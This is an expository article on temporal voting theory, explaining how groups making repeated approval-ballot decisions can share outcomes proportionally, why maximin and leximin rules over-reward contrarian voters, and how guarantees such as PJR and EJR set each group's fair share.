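# Proportional representation across many decisions: sharing outcomes fairly without giving contrarian voters extra weight

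## How a group makes a series of decisions by vote

Temporal voting is a branch of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. It deals with groups that vote repeatedly, such as a university department that hires someone every year, colleagues who agree on a meeting time every month, or coalition parties that work through a programme issue by issue. Each vote produces one outcome for everybody. Researchers ask how a group should choose outcomes across the whole series, and in particular what people are entitled to if they would lose every vote when the group counts each one separately.

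*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) starts with the example of five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. If they hold a new vote each week, they go to a French restaurant every time, yet Lackner takes it as obvious that a fair plan would have about 60% French dinners and 40% Indian ones.

### The model

The notation follows *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2026). A group of $n$ voters makes $T$ decisions, one per round. In round $j$, the group chooses from a set of alternatives $C_j$, which may be entirely different from the previous round's set (for example, a new pool of job applicants each year). Each voter $i$ submits an approval ballot $A_j^i \subseteq C_j$, the set of alternatives she accepts in that round, which can contain one alternative, several, or none. The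 group then chooses exactly one alternative, $d_j$.

After $T$ rounds there is a sequence of decisions $D = (d_1, \dots, d_T)$, and voter $i$'s satisfaction is the number of rounds in which she approves the chosen alternative:

$$U_D^i = |\{\, j : d_j \in A_j^i \,\}|.$$

A voter's satisfaction is the number of rounds in which she approves the choice. If she approves the choice in four rounds out of ten, her satisfaction is 4, whichever four they were. Some papers call this count her utility. A voting rule is any procedure that turns the ballots into a sequence of decisions.

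### What goes wrong when the most popular alternative always wins

The standard procedure is to choose the most approved alternative in each round, regardless of earlier rounds, which amounts to a majority vote each time. Chandak and colleagues point out that if the same 51% of voters agree with one another in every round, they get their way in every decision, and the other 49% at most break ties. With 100 voters and 100 rounds, 51 people can end with a satisfaction of 100 and 49 with zero.

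A bloc can win every round without being a majority. If voters split into camps of 40%, 30% and 30% that never approve the same option, the largest camp wins every time, although the other 60% of voters approve none of the winning options.

There is a real argument for the procedure, though. Add up everybody's satisfaction. Each round contributes one point for every voter who approves the choice, so the grand total is

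$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_D^i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} |\{\, i : d_j \in A_j^i \,\}|,$$

and the group can make the right-hand side as large as possible by maximising each round's term by itself. Round-by-round majority does exactly that, so no other rule can ever reach a higher total. The trouble is that the sum takes no account of who gets the points. In the 100-voter example the total is 5,100. Give the bloc 51 rounds and the others 49, and the total becomes $51 \times 51 + 49 \times 49 = 5{,}002$. That is a loss of under 2%, in return for which 49 people go from nothing to 49 satisfied rounds each.

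Guaranteeing fair shares sometimes lowers the total by much more. In *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, Teh (2026) compared the highest possible total with the highest possible when every group gets its share. He constructed elections, with about as many rounds as voters, in which the ratio of the first to the second grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. These are worst cases, but they rule out any general claim that guaranteeing fair shares barely lowers the total.

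Voters who always lose may also stop taking part. Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting: The Axiomatic Lens*, give this as one reason to want another rule, because a group that loses its dissatisfied voters also loses their information, and its decisions represent fewer people.

### Why a series allows compromises that a single decision does not

*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) describes a couple, Alice and Bob, choosing a restaurant. Alice likes Italian food and dislikes Indian, while Bob likes Indian and dislikes Italian. If dinner is the only decision, one of them has to accept food they dislike. If they are also going to see a film, Bob may accept Italian food in return for choosing the film.

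In the model, a single round leaves each voter with a satisfaction of 0 or 1, and if two camps have no alternative in common, one camp gets 0. Over ten rounds, the same two camps can divide the decisions ten to nothing, six to four, or in any other proportion, and no single round has to include an alternative that both camps like. The group does need to keep track of its past decisions, because the restaurant it should pick in week seven depends on where it went in weeks one to six.

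Taking turns would be enough if the camps never changed, but they do. In an example from AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024), a plain-language account of the research by Chandak and colleagues, five friends choose an outing each week for five weeks. Three would happily go to the cinema every time. The other two both want the amusement park for the first three weeks, but after that they want different things from each other. The cinema has the most support every week. The other two friends are owed something, but it isn't clear how much, or whether they still count as a group after week three.

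### Three aims a group might have

A group can try to maximize total satisfaction, which leads to round-by-round majority. It can try to make the least satisfied voter as satisfied as possible, which is called the maximin or egalitarian rule. Many outcomes may tie under maximin, and a refinement called leximin breaks the ties by looking at the second-worst-off voter, then the third, and so on. Or the group can try to give like-minded voters a share of the decisions roughly equal to their share of the group. For Lackner's five friends over ten dinners, these aims lead to different results, as follows.

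| Aim | French dinners | Indian dinners | Satisfaction of each French-food voter | Satisfaction of each Indian-food voter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Best worst case (maximin) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Shares by group size | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 26 |

Maximin and proportional shares look similar here because the two camps are nearly the same size, but they are not similar in general. Under maximin, it makes no difference how many people share the least satisfied voter's view, which starts to matter when nobody else shares it.

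Sharing outcomes in proportion to group size requires a definition of a group. In this literature, any set of voters counts as an agreeing group in a round if they all approve at least one alternative in common. The same person therefore belongs to many overlapping groups, which can change from round to round. The guarantees differ in how they treat groups that agree only in some rounds, and in how many members a decision must please to count as satisfying the group.

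### How much the group knows in advance

An offline rule uses the ballots from all $T$ rounds before fixing any decision. It suits a coalition that negotiates its whole programme before taking office, when every issue and every party's position is known. An online rule's choice in round $j$ depends only on the ballots up to and including round $j$. A department that hires for as long as it exists needs a rule of this kind. A semi-online rule uses the ballots so far and the number $T$. It suits a group that knows how many decisions it will make but not what people will want, such as the friends who have booked ten weekly dinners.

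Foresight helps because agreement can be temporary. One trip to the amusement park in the first three weeks satisfies both members of the outvoted pair. From week four on, an outing picked for one of them does nothing for the other. A group with all the ballots in hand can schedule the trip early, while a group deciding week by week cannot know that the chance to satisfy both at once is about to end. An advantage of online rules, Chandak and colleagues note, is that any guarantee such a rule satisfies for every possible series also holds after each round, because the rule takes no account of when the series ends.

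### Contrarian voters

Some voters agree with almost nobody. Lackner has a measure, which he calls support, that makes this easy to state. A voter's support in round $j$ is the largest fraction of the electorate that approves some one alternative on her ballot:

$$\mathrm{supp}_j(i) = \frac{1}{n} \max_{c \in A_j^i} |\{\, u : c \in A_j^u \,\}|.$$

Each of the French-food friends has support 3/5, and each of the Indian-food friends has support 2/5. If a sixth friend joined who only wanted Ethiopian food, her support would be 1/6, the lowest possible value for someone who approves anything. A contrarian voter is someone like her, who shares her approvals with few or no others in most rounds. This definition has no sharp threshold, and the arguments about voting rules don't need one.

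Calling a voter contrarian implies nothing about their motives or whether they are right. A lone dissenter on a hiring committee may be the only member who understands the candidate's field, or may just enjoy being difficult, and the ballots can be identical in both cases. A voter can be in the minority without being contrarian. Each member of a 49% bloc that loses every vote has very high support, because nearly half the voters agree with them. Whether someone is contrarian also depends on the group. The friend who wants Ethiopian food stops being contrarian once enough people with her tastes join the table.

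Rules that protect small groups protect all of them alike, because the ballots contain no information about the merits of a view. Lackner thinks including minorities and individuals is generally good, but says it is not necessarily good in high-stakes politics, where some extremist opinions are harmful to society.

### Where the ideas come from

The problem of fair shares is much older than the model. In nineteenth-century Sweden, cities with several members of parliament elected them by the Block Vote, in which each voter names as many candidates as there are seats and the candidates with the most votes win. *Phragmén's and Thiele's Election Methods* (Janson, 2016) recounts that once parties began to organise, it became clear that the Block Vote tends to give all the seats to the largest party. This is the 51% problem with seats in place of rounds. The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén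 proposed a remedy in 1894, and the Dane Thorvald Thiele responded with a different one in 1895. Both kept the old ballot, now called an approval ballot, on which voters could name any candidates they liked regardless of party. They changed only the counting, so that voters who had already helped to elect someone had less influence on the next seat.

From 1909, Sweden used Thiele's method, combined with another rule, to distribute seats within parties. Several results looked unfair, and in 1921 Sweden replaced Thiele's method with a version of Phragmén's method for ranked ballots. That version is still in Swedish election law, though it has rarely mattered since 1998.

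The subject revived in the mid-2010s, when computer scientists working on committee elections with approval ballots began to define precisely what a group of like-minded voters is owed, under the name "justified representation". A committee election fills its seats with different people from one list, whereas in a series of decisions the same alternative can win many times, and the alternatives and alliances can change between rounds.

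Conitzer and colleagues studied how to make several separate decisions fairly, which they called public decision making. Their model is offline, and each person assigns a number to every alternative. They considered fairness to individuals, requiring that each of the $n$ people get at least $1/n$ of the value she would get if she decided everything herself. No rule can always meet this requirement. For example, if Alice and Bob must choose a single dinner and want different ones, each is due half the value of a satisfying dinner, but one of them gets none. Most of the paper is therefore about weaker requirements that a rule can guarantee.

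Lackner introduced the online setting in 2020 under the name "perpetual voting". He also focused mainly on guarantees for individuals, such as a limit on how many rounds a voter can go without a decision she approves. Bulteau and colleagues (2021) introduced guarantees for groups across rounds in *Justified Representation for Perpetual Voting* and proved that outcomes meeting their conditions always exist. They also asked 190 people which outcomes seemed desirable in simple cases, and about half gave answers that fit at least one of the paper's notions of fairness. This offers some support for the idea that people find proportional shares intuitive, though the responses were far from a consensus.

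Bulteau and colleagues conjectured that no fast algorithm could find such outcomes. Chandak, Goel and Peters refuted this at the 2024 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence by showing that an adaptation of Phragmén's 1894 method can find them quickly; the journal version appeared in February 2026. They have since renamed their guarantees, so the conference paper's "Strong EJR" (Extended Justified Representation) is now EJR, and its "EJR" is now Weak EJR. Terminology is inconsistent across the whole field. Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh observed in *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (2023) that each strand of work had used a slightly different model, and they proposed a common framework.

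### What the model takes for granted

The same $n$ people vote in every round. Real committees gain and lose members, and Lackner leaves open how much weight a voter who joins in round fifty should get, and how to treat a voter who missed the last ten rounds without giving her an advantage for being absent. He expects the answers to depend on the voting rule.

All rounds count equally. A voter's satisfaction rises by one whether the group chooses a new professor they approve of or a caterer they approve of for the welcome party. Conitzer and colleagues use numerical utilities, which can express that one decision matters more than another. Approval ballots are the special case in which every utility is 0 or 1.

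The decisions are also assumed to be independent, meaning that what a voter approves in one round does not depend on the outcome of another. This assumption is often false. For example, a department that has just hired two economists may not want a third, however good. Chandak and colleagues concede that the issues in many of their own applications are not fully independent. They add that under an online rule, voters can at least adjust their later ballots to what the group has already decided.

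Finally, approval ballots only let a voter say yes or no to each alternative. In *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026) let voters rank the alternatives instead, and asked for decisions that are proportional wherever one draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Some guarantees still hold with rankings. A group can always achieve EJR with approval ballots if it knows them all in advance, but with rankings there are cases where no sequence of decisions satisfies even the weak form of EJR.

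## Why maximising the worst-off voter's satisfaction favours contrarians

For the five friends choosing between French and Indian food, maximin gives each cuisine five dinners, which is close to the proportional split of six French and four Indian. But it would still give each cuisine five dinners if three hundred people wanted French food and two wanted Indian.

### Maximin and leximin

Take any sequence of decisions $D$, count each voter's satisfaction, and write the $n$ numbers in order from lowest to highest:

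$$s(D) = (s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n), \qquad s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_n.$$

*Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) defines both rules with this list. The maximin rule returns a sequence with the largest possible $s_1$, whatever the other numbers are. Under leximin, the better of two sequences is the one with the higher number at the first position where their lists differ.

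The same rules can also be written as a weighted sum, $\alpha_1 s_1 + \dots + \alpha_n s_n$. Round-by-round majority gives every position the same weight. Maximin uses the weights $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$. Leximin uses $(1, \tfrac{1}{Tn}, \tfrac{1}{T^2n^2}, \dots)$, which for 100 voters and four rounds begins 1, 1/400, 1/160,000. These weights fall so steeply that one extra satisfied round at a low position outweighs any possible combined loss at the higher positions.

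A voter with common tastes becomes more satisfied whenever the group serves anybody who shares them, while a contrarian does so only in the rounds that the group spends on her. To keep her as satisfied as everyone else, the group has to spend as many rounds on her alone as it spends on the favourite of ninety other people. Because $s_2$ to $s_n$ have zero weight, disappointing those ninety in her rounds does not lower the objective, as long as none of them becomes less satisfied than she is.

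Unlike a round-by-round majority outcome, a maximin outcome is also NP-hard to find, which means that no known algorithm finds one quickly for every large election.

### Three electorates

Lackner and colleagues illustrate the rules with 100 voters and four rounds. In every round 66 voters approve only $a$, 33 approve only $b$, and one approves only $c$.

| Outcome | Satisfaction of the 66 | Satisfaction of the 33 | Satisfaction of the one | Total |
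|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,a,a,a)$, round-by-round majority | 4 | 0 | 0 | 264 |
| $(a,a,b,c)$, leximin | 2 | 1 | 1 | 166 |
| $(a,b,c,c)$, also allowed by maximin | 1 | 1 | 2 | 101 |

Maximin allows any outcome that includes each of $a$, $b$ and $c$ at least once, because the lowest satisfaction is then 1 and cannot be higher. This includes $(a,b,c,c)$, in which 1% of the voters get half the decisions. Lackner and colleagues call this outcome "rather questionable". Leximin excludes it and gives the spare round to the 66. (A proportional rule would choose $a$ three times and $b$ once.)

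Leximin does not solve the problem, even with many more than four rounds. Suppose the same 100 voters make 100 decisions. The lowest satisfaction can reach 33, but only if each of the three camps gets at least 33 rounds. Leximin therefore gives 34 rounds to the camp of 66, 33 to the camp of 33 and 33 to the single voter, whose proportional share would be one. The tie-break affects only the one round left over after the equal split.

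Leximin divides the rounds almost equally among camps here, whatever their size. If there are $g$ camps, no two of which ever approve the same alternative, the least satisfied voter can be satisfied in at most $\lfloor T/g \rfloor$ rounds ($T/g$ rounded down). Leximin reaches this maximum by giving every camp at least $\lfloor T/g \rfloor$ rounds, so a camp of one voter is guaranteed as many rounds as a camp of 66.

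The effect is starker with yes/no questions, since there are only two sides. Suppose 99 voters say yes to each of ten proposals and one voter says no to each. If the group accepts $x$ proposals, each of the 99 has a satisfaction of $x$ and the dissenter has $10 - x$. The minimum is largest at $x = 5$, so maximin splits the decisions evenly. Leximin gives the same result, because no other $x$ ties for the largest minimum. Total satisfaction is 500, compared with 990 if the group accepts all ten proposals.

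In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) study groups that answer several yes/no questions at once, where the answers may constrain one another logically. They point out that if two people disagree, an egalitarian rule favours a compromise between them, and that this compromise stays the same however many more people join one side.

The dissenter also gains more the more she disagrees. Suppose she agrees with the majority on six of the ten proposals and opposes it on four. If the group gives way on $x$ of the four, each of the other 99 voters is satisfied on $10 - x$ proposals and she is satisfied on $6 + x$. These are equal at $x = 2$, so the group gives way on two proposals, compared with five if she opposed all ten. In general the group gives way on half of the proposals she disputes, which gives her a reason to exaggerate her disagreement.

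In a third case, 90 voters always agree and ten loners each want something that nobody else wants. Over 11 rounds, the group can satisfy everybody once, but only by giving one round to the 90 and one to each loner. The loners, who are ten per cent of the voters, then decide ten of the 11 rounds. The total satisfaction is 100, compared with 990 if the 90 decided every round.

With one round fewer, there are ten rounds for 11 camps, so at least one camp gets nothing and the lowest satisfaction is 0 whatever the group does. Maximin therefore ranks all outcomes equally, including giving all ten rounds to the 90 and giving all ten to one loner. Leximin breaks the tie by leaving as few people as possible with nothing, so it gives one round to the 90 and one to each of nine loners, and leaves out the tenth loner.

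Committee elections have the same problem. The committee version of maximin minimises the largest distance between the committee and any ballot, where distance is the number of candidates on whom the two differ. Electowiki's *Minimax approval* gives a six-seat example in which 100 voters support one list of three candidates, 100 support a second list, and one voter supports a third. The rule elects two candidates from each list, so the single voter's list gets the same number of seats as each list with 100 supporters.

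*A minimax procedure for electing committees* (Brams, Kilgour and Sanver, 2007), which introduced the procedure, gave a ballot more weight the closer it was to other voters' ballots. *How to Elect A Representative Committee using Approval Balloting* (Kilgour, Brams and Sanver, 2007), the abstract of a conference talk, described weighting methods as a way to reduce the influence of voters with extreme views. Weighting does address the problem, but because the weights depend only on how unusual a ballot is, they also reduce the influence of someone whose ballot is unusual for a good reason.

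### The case for maximin

The best-known philosophical defence comes from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. He argued that they would accept social and economic inequalities only if these most benefited the least advantaged.

Rawls's principle concerns people's prospects in life, such as the income and wealth they can expect, not how often they win votes. He put equal political liberties under a separate principle that takes priority. A well-paid professor who loses every hiring vote in her department is not among the least advantaged in his sense, so his argument offers little direct support for giving her a third of the appointments.

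One can still apply the veil to voting. *On Dividing Justly* (Yaari and Bar-Hillel, 1984) describes how economists, including John Harsanyi, used a similar device to argue for the highest total instead, by imagining a decision maker who has an equal chance of being each person affected. In the electorate with ten loners and 11 rounds, such a person has a 90% chance of belonging to the large camp. Round-by-round majority gives her an average of 9.9 satisfied rounds, with a 10% risk of none, while maximin guarantees her one. She would choose maximin only if she were extremely averse to getting none.

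Maximin does compare well with another egalitarian aim, making everyone equally satisfied. Botan and colleagues call this the equity property, which requires the largest gap in satisfaction between any two people to be as small as possible. They prove that no rule can satisfy both equity and maximin, using an example with two people, six yes/no questions and a restricted set of permissible answers. One permissible outcome matches the first person's views on five questions and the second person's on three. Another matches each person's views on two. Maximin selects the first outcome, while the equity property requires the second, which is worse for both people.

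Maximin never chooses an outcome if another is better for every voter, because the better outcome also has a higher lowest satisfaction. Botan and colleagues describe a situation that suits the equity property, in which a kindergarten teacher chooses toys and wants above all to avoid envy. They accept that she may choose toys that none of the children really likes.

People also often choose the maximin option when they decide on behalf of others. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) studied how a robot or other decision maker should serve people with different tastes, a question that has since led researchers to try maximin in training language models. They asked participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to act as a hotel manager who serves a single drink to two guests. Participants saw 20 tables, each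 listing four drinks with numbers for how much each guest would enjoy them. In one table, the best drink for the worse-off guest had values of 5 and 8, while the drink with the highest total had values of 4 and 11.

Gates and colleagues then estimated which aim best explained each participant's choices: the highest total enjoyment, the best result for the worse-off guest (maximin), equality between the guests, or the greatest enjoyment for any one guest. In the basic version, with 36 participants, maximin was the best explanation for 83%. In another version, participants imagined being one of the two guests without knowing which. This resembles the veil of ignorance, which Rawls used to defend maximin, but maximin was the best explanation for only 48%. The difference may not mean much, though, since an overall test found no significant difference between the versions.

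Another experiment is closer to voting over time, because participants served the same two guests twice, choosing from the same four drinks each time. When Gates and colleagues added up each guest's enjoyment over both drinks, maximin best described 87% of the 24 participants. When they treated each drink as a separate decision, the figures were 58% for the first and 46% for the second. People seem to have kept a running total and used the second drink to make up for a bad first one.

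This is good evidence that people care about the worst-off person and think across a series, but not that they would accept the 99-to-one result. With two guests, each guest is half the group, so equal shares and proportional shares are the same. Gates and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their findings hold for larger groups. An experiment with ten guests, nine of whom wanted the same drink, would come much closer to testing what maximin does in an election.

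### Needs and rare tastes

Yaari and Bar-Hillel asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two men, Jones and Smith. In one version the men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 from each grapefruit or avocado. The maximin division gives Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else, so each gets 800 milligrams. Of 163 respondents, 82% chose it as the most just.

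In the other version, the men simply like the fruit. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, and Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The arithmetic is identical, but only 28% of 122 respondents chose the same division, while 35% gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, which produces the highest total. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also varied how much Smith benefited from the fruit.

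| Difference between the men | Smith's figure (Jones's is 100) | Chose the maximin division | Chose the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 50 | 82% | 2% |
| Need | 20 | 82% | 3% |
| Need | 9.1 | 38% | 12% |
| Taste | 50 | 28% | 35% |
| Taste | 20 | 6% | 47% |

Most respondents compensated Smith when his body used the fruit less well, but almost nobody did when he merely cared less for it. Even for needs, support fell once compensating Smith left Jones with very little. In the 9.1 case, the maximin division leaves Jones with two of the 12 grapefruit. It was still the most popular answer, but most of the 52 respondents chose something else.

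The experiment concerned dividing goods between two people, so its percentages don't carry over to elections. But it shows that people want to know why someone is badly off before they decide what she is owed, and approval ballots don't contain that information. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) begins with friends planning an outing. One can't go to the park because of an allergy and doesn't care for the films at the cinema. Another can't go dancing because of a broken leg. An approval ballot would record the dislike of the films and the broken leg in the same way, as an option not approved.

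A rule that works from ballots alone must therefore treat the two friends alike, and maximin handles both cases badly. If the lone dissenter on the ten proposals just has unusual tastes, five decisions are far more than one person in a hundred can reasonably claim. If each yes would make her ill, five decisions in her favour still leave her ill five times. When the need is serious, the group should remove the harmful option before it votes, as decent friends would do with the dance hall, and then choose a voting rule for the remaining options.

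### What a group can achieve for its least satisfied voter

A group that still wants to protect its least satisfied voter may have to make each decision before seeing later ballots. Kozachinskiy and colleagues studied how well such an online rule can do. They count each voter's disappointments, the rounds in which she does not approve the choice, and look for a rule that keeps the highest count as low as possible. Over a fixed number of rounds, this is equivalent to maximin.

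Not every voter can do well if some of them always disagree. If one person approves only pizza every week and another only curry, one of them must lose at least half the time. Kozachinskiy and colleagues therefore measure how often voters conflict. Let $k$ be the largest number of alternatives in any round. A set of voters is in conflict in a round if there is no alternative they all approve. The conflict number $C$ is the largest number of rounds in which any one set of at most $k$ voters is in conflict. When there are two alternatives and everyone approves at least one, $C$ is the largest number of rounds in which any one pair of voters is in conflict.

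For any $C$, there are series in which every rule leaves somebody with at least $C/k$ disappointments. The 99-to-one electorate is one of them: the dissenter clashes with any other voter in all ten rounds, so $C/k = 10/2 = 5$. In the other direction, the group always has a strategy that keeps every voter's disappointments below roughly

$$T^{\,1-1/k}\, C^{\,1/k},$$

apart from a factor that grows only with the logarithms of $C$ and the number of voters. With two alternatives, this is about $\sqrt{TC}$. If $C$ stays fixed while the series gets longer, the fraction of rounds that even the unluckiest voter loses shrinks towards zero. So a group in which no small set of people clashes often can do very well for everybody, whereas one thoroughgoing contrarian is enough to destroy the guarantee.

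The proof shows that such a strategy exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also give a simple rule with a somewhat weaker guarantee. Every voter starts with a weight of 1, and each disappointment multiplies that weight by $1 + \varepsilon$, for some small $\varepsilon$. In each round the group chooses the alternative whose opponents have the smallest combined weight. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a voter with ten disappointments has a weight of about 2.6, so three voters with no disappointments can still outvote her.

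A more obvious method, serving whoever has the most disappointments so far, does much worse. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove this with a series of choices between pizza and curry. In round one, one voter wants only pizza, another wants only curry, and everybody else accepts both. One of the two loses, say the curry voter. In round two she wants only pizza, and everyone who accepted both in round one now wants only curry. She has the most disappointments, so the method chooses pizza, and everyone who wanted curry loses. The first two voters accept everything from then on, and the pattern repeats with the next pair.

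In one series of 100 rounds with 100 voters, somebody is disappointed 50 times, although no two voters clash more than once. The method fails because it gives one voter priority over nearly everyone else when she has been disappointed only once more than they have. Round-by-round majority voting does even worse in the worst case. In another series with equally rare clashes, one voter loses every round by a single vote, each time to a different pair of opponents.

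These examples are deliberate worst cases that real groups are unlikely to face. But they show the difference between maximin as an overall aim and maximin as a rule for choosing in each round. Over a long series of decisions with few clashes, even a group that cares only about its least satisfied member does better if it counts how many people each choice would disappoint.

### When maximin is the better aim

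Maximin makes sense when every voter has an equal claim regardless of how many others agree with her. Two flatmates are in this position, and so are partners who have agreed to share control equally. A string trio choosing its repertoire might be another case. It can't perform if its least satisfied member leaves, so two players who like Haydn shouldn't simply outvote the third.

Maximising the worst-off voter's satisfaction also makes sense when people have to live with a result for years and the main aim is to keep it bearable. Botan and colleagues give the example of a student union buying paintings for its office. Most members love pop art, and a few would hate an office full of it. Avoiding strong dislike seems wiser than delighting the majority, even though the few may have no special need. But the number of objectors matters. If only one member in two hundred objects to anything painted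 after 1800, few people would think that half the paintings should suit her taste.

Finally, maximin suits benefits that meet real needs and add up over time, such as a mobile clinic that visits one village each week. A village that has had no visits has a stronger claim to the next one than a village that has had ten, even if it is smaller. Once everyone has enough, that argument weakens. *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes* (Tesfatsion, 1985) studies a similar way of dividing goods, which meets needs first and then divides the rest equally. A group that votes could likewise reserve some rounds for urgent needs and use a different rule for the others. It would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a need, because that can't be determined from the ballots.

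## Setting each group's fair share of the decisions

Proportional rules rest on the principle that if a fraction $\alpha$ of the voters agree in a fraction $\beta$ of the rounds, they should get their way in a fraction $\alpha \cdot \beta$ of all decisions. For example, if 30 out of 100 voters agree in 40 out of 100 rounds, they should get their way in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the decisions, or 12 rounds. Applying this to real ballots requires a way to handle fractional results and a definition of when a group has got its way.

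### From a percentage to a number of rounds

Take a group of voters $S$ that agrees in $k$ of the $T$ rounds. Under the definitions of Chandak and colleagues, $S$ deserves $\ell$ satisfied rounds if

$$|S| \ge \ell \cdot \frac{n}{k}.$$

The largest whole number $\ell$ that fits is $\lfloor k\,|S|/n \rfloor$, the group's exact share rounded down. With 100 voters and 40 rounds of agreement, $n/k$ is 2.5, so a group deserves one round for every 2.5 members. Thirty voters deserve 12 rounds, as do 31, and two voters deserve none.

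Rounding matters most in a short series. In the previous section's electorate of 66, 33 and one voter, the exact shares of four rounds are 2.64, 1.32 and 0.04. Rounded down, the groups deserve two rounds, one round and none, and nobody has a claim to the fourth. The outcome $(a,a,a,b)$ passes, but so does leximin's $(a,a,b,c)$. Round-by-round majority fails because the 33 get nothing, and $(a,b,c,c)$ fails because the 66 get only one round. Over 100 rounds the shares are whole numbers that add up to 100, so only a split of 66, 33 and one passes, and leximin's nearly equal split fails.

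These shares are minimums, with no maximum. A contrarian is limited to her share only if other groups' claims use up the remaining rounds. In 2023, Martin Lackner and Jan Maly proposed a cap for groups whose members submit identical ballots and share no approvals with anyone else. Such a group could win at most its exact share, rounded up. Chandak and colleagues report that none of the three proportional rules they study satisfies this cap.

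Rounding down can leave even a majority with no guaranteed decisions. In *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, Phillips, Elkind and colleagues (2025) describe a single round with three voters, two of whom want one alternative while the third wants another. The pair's exact share is two thirds of a decision, which rounds down to zero, so the third voter's alternative may win.

### Four guarantees

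Proportional Justified Representation (PJR) requires at least $\ell$ rounds in which some member of the group approves the chosen alternative. It can be a different member each time, so when $\ell$ is ten, PJR can be met even if no member approves ten of the decisions. Extended Justified Representation (EJR) requires a single member to approve the chosen alternative in at least $\ell$ rounds. Weak PJR and Weak EJR apply the same requirements only to groups that agree in every round.

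| Guarantee | Groups covered | Rounds deserved | Who must approve the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak PJR | Those that agree in all $T$ rounds | $\lfloor T\lvert S\rvert/n \rfloor$ | Some member, possibly a different one each time |
| PJR | Those that agree in any $k$ rounds | $\lfloor k\lvert S\rvert/n \rfloor$ | Some member, possibly a different one each time |
| Weak EJR | Those that agree in all $T$ rounds | $\lfloor T\lvert S\rvert/n \rfloor$ | One and the same member |
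| EJR | Those that agree in any $k$ rounds | $\lfloor k\lvert S\rvert/n \rfloor$ | One and the same member |

Voters don't have to register as a group, because the guarantees cover every set of voters that is large enough and agrees often enough. Rounds in which a group's members disagree can also satisfy the group.

Papers use different names for these conditions. The older "EJR" of Chandak and colleagues is now called Weak EJR. Bulteau and colleagues call Weak PJR "all periods intersection PJR" and PJR "some periods intersection PJR". Phillips and colleagues use "strong EJR" for a more demanding condition, which is impossible to meet in some elections.

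Chandak and colleagues illustrate the guarantees with four voters and eight rounds.

| Voter | Approves in rounds 1–6 | Approves in rounds 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a, b$ | $a, b$ |
| 2 | $a, c$ | $a, c$ |
| 3 | $d$ | $e$ |
| 4 | $d$ | $f$ |

Voters 1 and 2 agree on $a$ in all eight rounds and make up half the electorate, so they deserve 8 × 2/4 = 4 rounds. Voters 3 and 4 agree in six rounds and deserve 6 × 2/4 = 3. Each voter alone deserves 8 × 1/4 = 2. The table compares two outcomes from the paper with a third that shows what the weak guarantees miss.

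| Outcome | Satisfaction of voters 1, 2, 3, 4 | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| $(b,b,c,c,d,d,e,f)$ | 2, 2, 3, 3 | Meets PJR, fails Weak EJR |
| $(d,d,d,d,a,a,a,a)$ | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Meets EJR |
| $(d,d,a,a,a,a,a,a)$ | 6, 6, 2, 2 | Meets Weak EJR, fails PJR |

Under $(b,b,c,c,d,d,e,f)$, voters 1 and 2 get their four rounds as a pair, but voter 1 approves only the two choices of $b$ and voter 2 only the two choices of $c$. This is wasteful, since both voters would have approved $a$ every time. Under $(d,d,a,a,a,a,a,a)$, voters 3 and 4 are satisfied in two rounds, although PJR entitles them to three as a pair. Weak EJR does not apply to the pair because they disagree at the end.

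EJR therefore implies the other three guarantees. PJR and Weak EJR each imply Weak PJR, but neither implies the other.

The gap between PJR and EJR widens as groups grow. Suppose 30 of 100 voters share a common favourite throughout 100 rounds, and each also approves a personal favourite that nobody else likes. Choosing each personal favourite once satisfies the group's PJR claim but gives each member a satisfaction of only 1. Under EJR, one of them must reach 30. The remaining 29 still agree in every round, so one of them must reach 29, and so on down to 1. The average satisfaction of the 30 voters is therefore at least 15.5. If they had identical ballots, PJR and EJR would guarantee them the same satisfaction, because every decision that pleased one of them would please them all.

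It is not always possible to give every member of a group the group's full share, because there can be too few rounds. Suppose six voters make three decisions, each time from the same five alternatives. One voter approves all five, and each of the others approves a different one. The first voter agrees with each of the other five, and each of these pairs is a third of the electorate, so it deserves one of the three rounds. Satisfying both members of every pair would take five different winners, but there are only three rounds.

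Plain Justified Representation (JR) is a much weaker guarantee, under which any group that deserves at least one round gets at least one. Over 100 rounds, JR guarantees 49% of the voters no more than it guarantees 1%, so it isn't proportional. However, Teh proves that when there are far more rounds than voters, the loss in total satisfaction from JR becomes negligible even in the worst case. His worst cases for PJR and EJR showed that they can cause a much larger loss.

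### What contrarians can claim

A voter who always approves something, but never what anyone else approves, counts as a group of one that agrees in every round. Among 100 voters, she deserves $\lfloor T/100 \rfloor$ of $T$ rounds, or one round in 100. Leximin gave the lone voter 33 rounds in 100, and half the rounds when the questions were yes or no.

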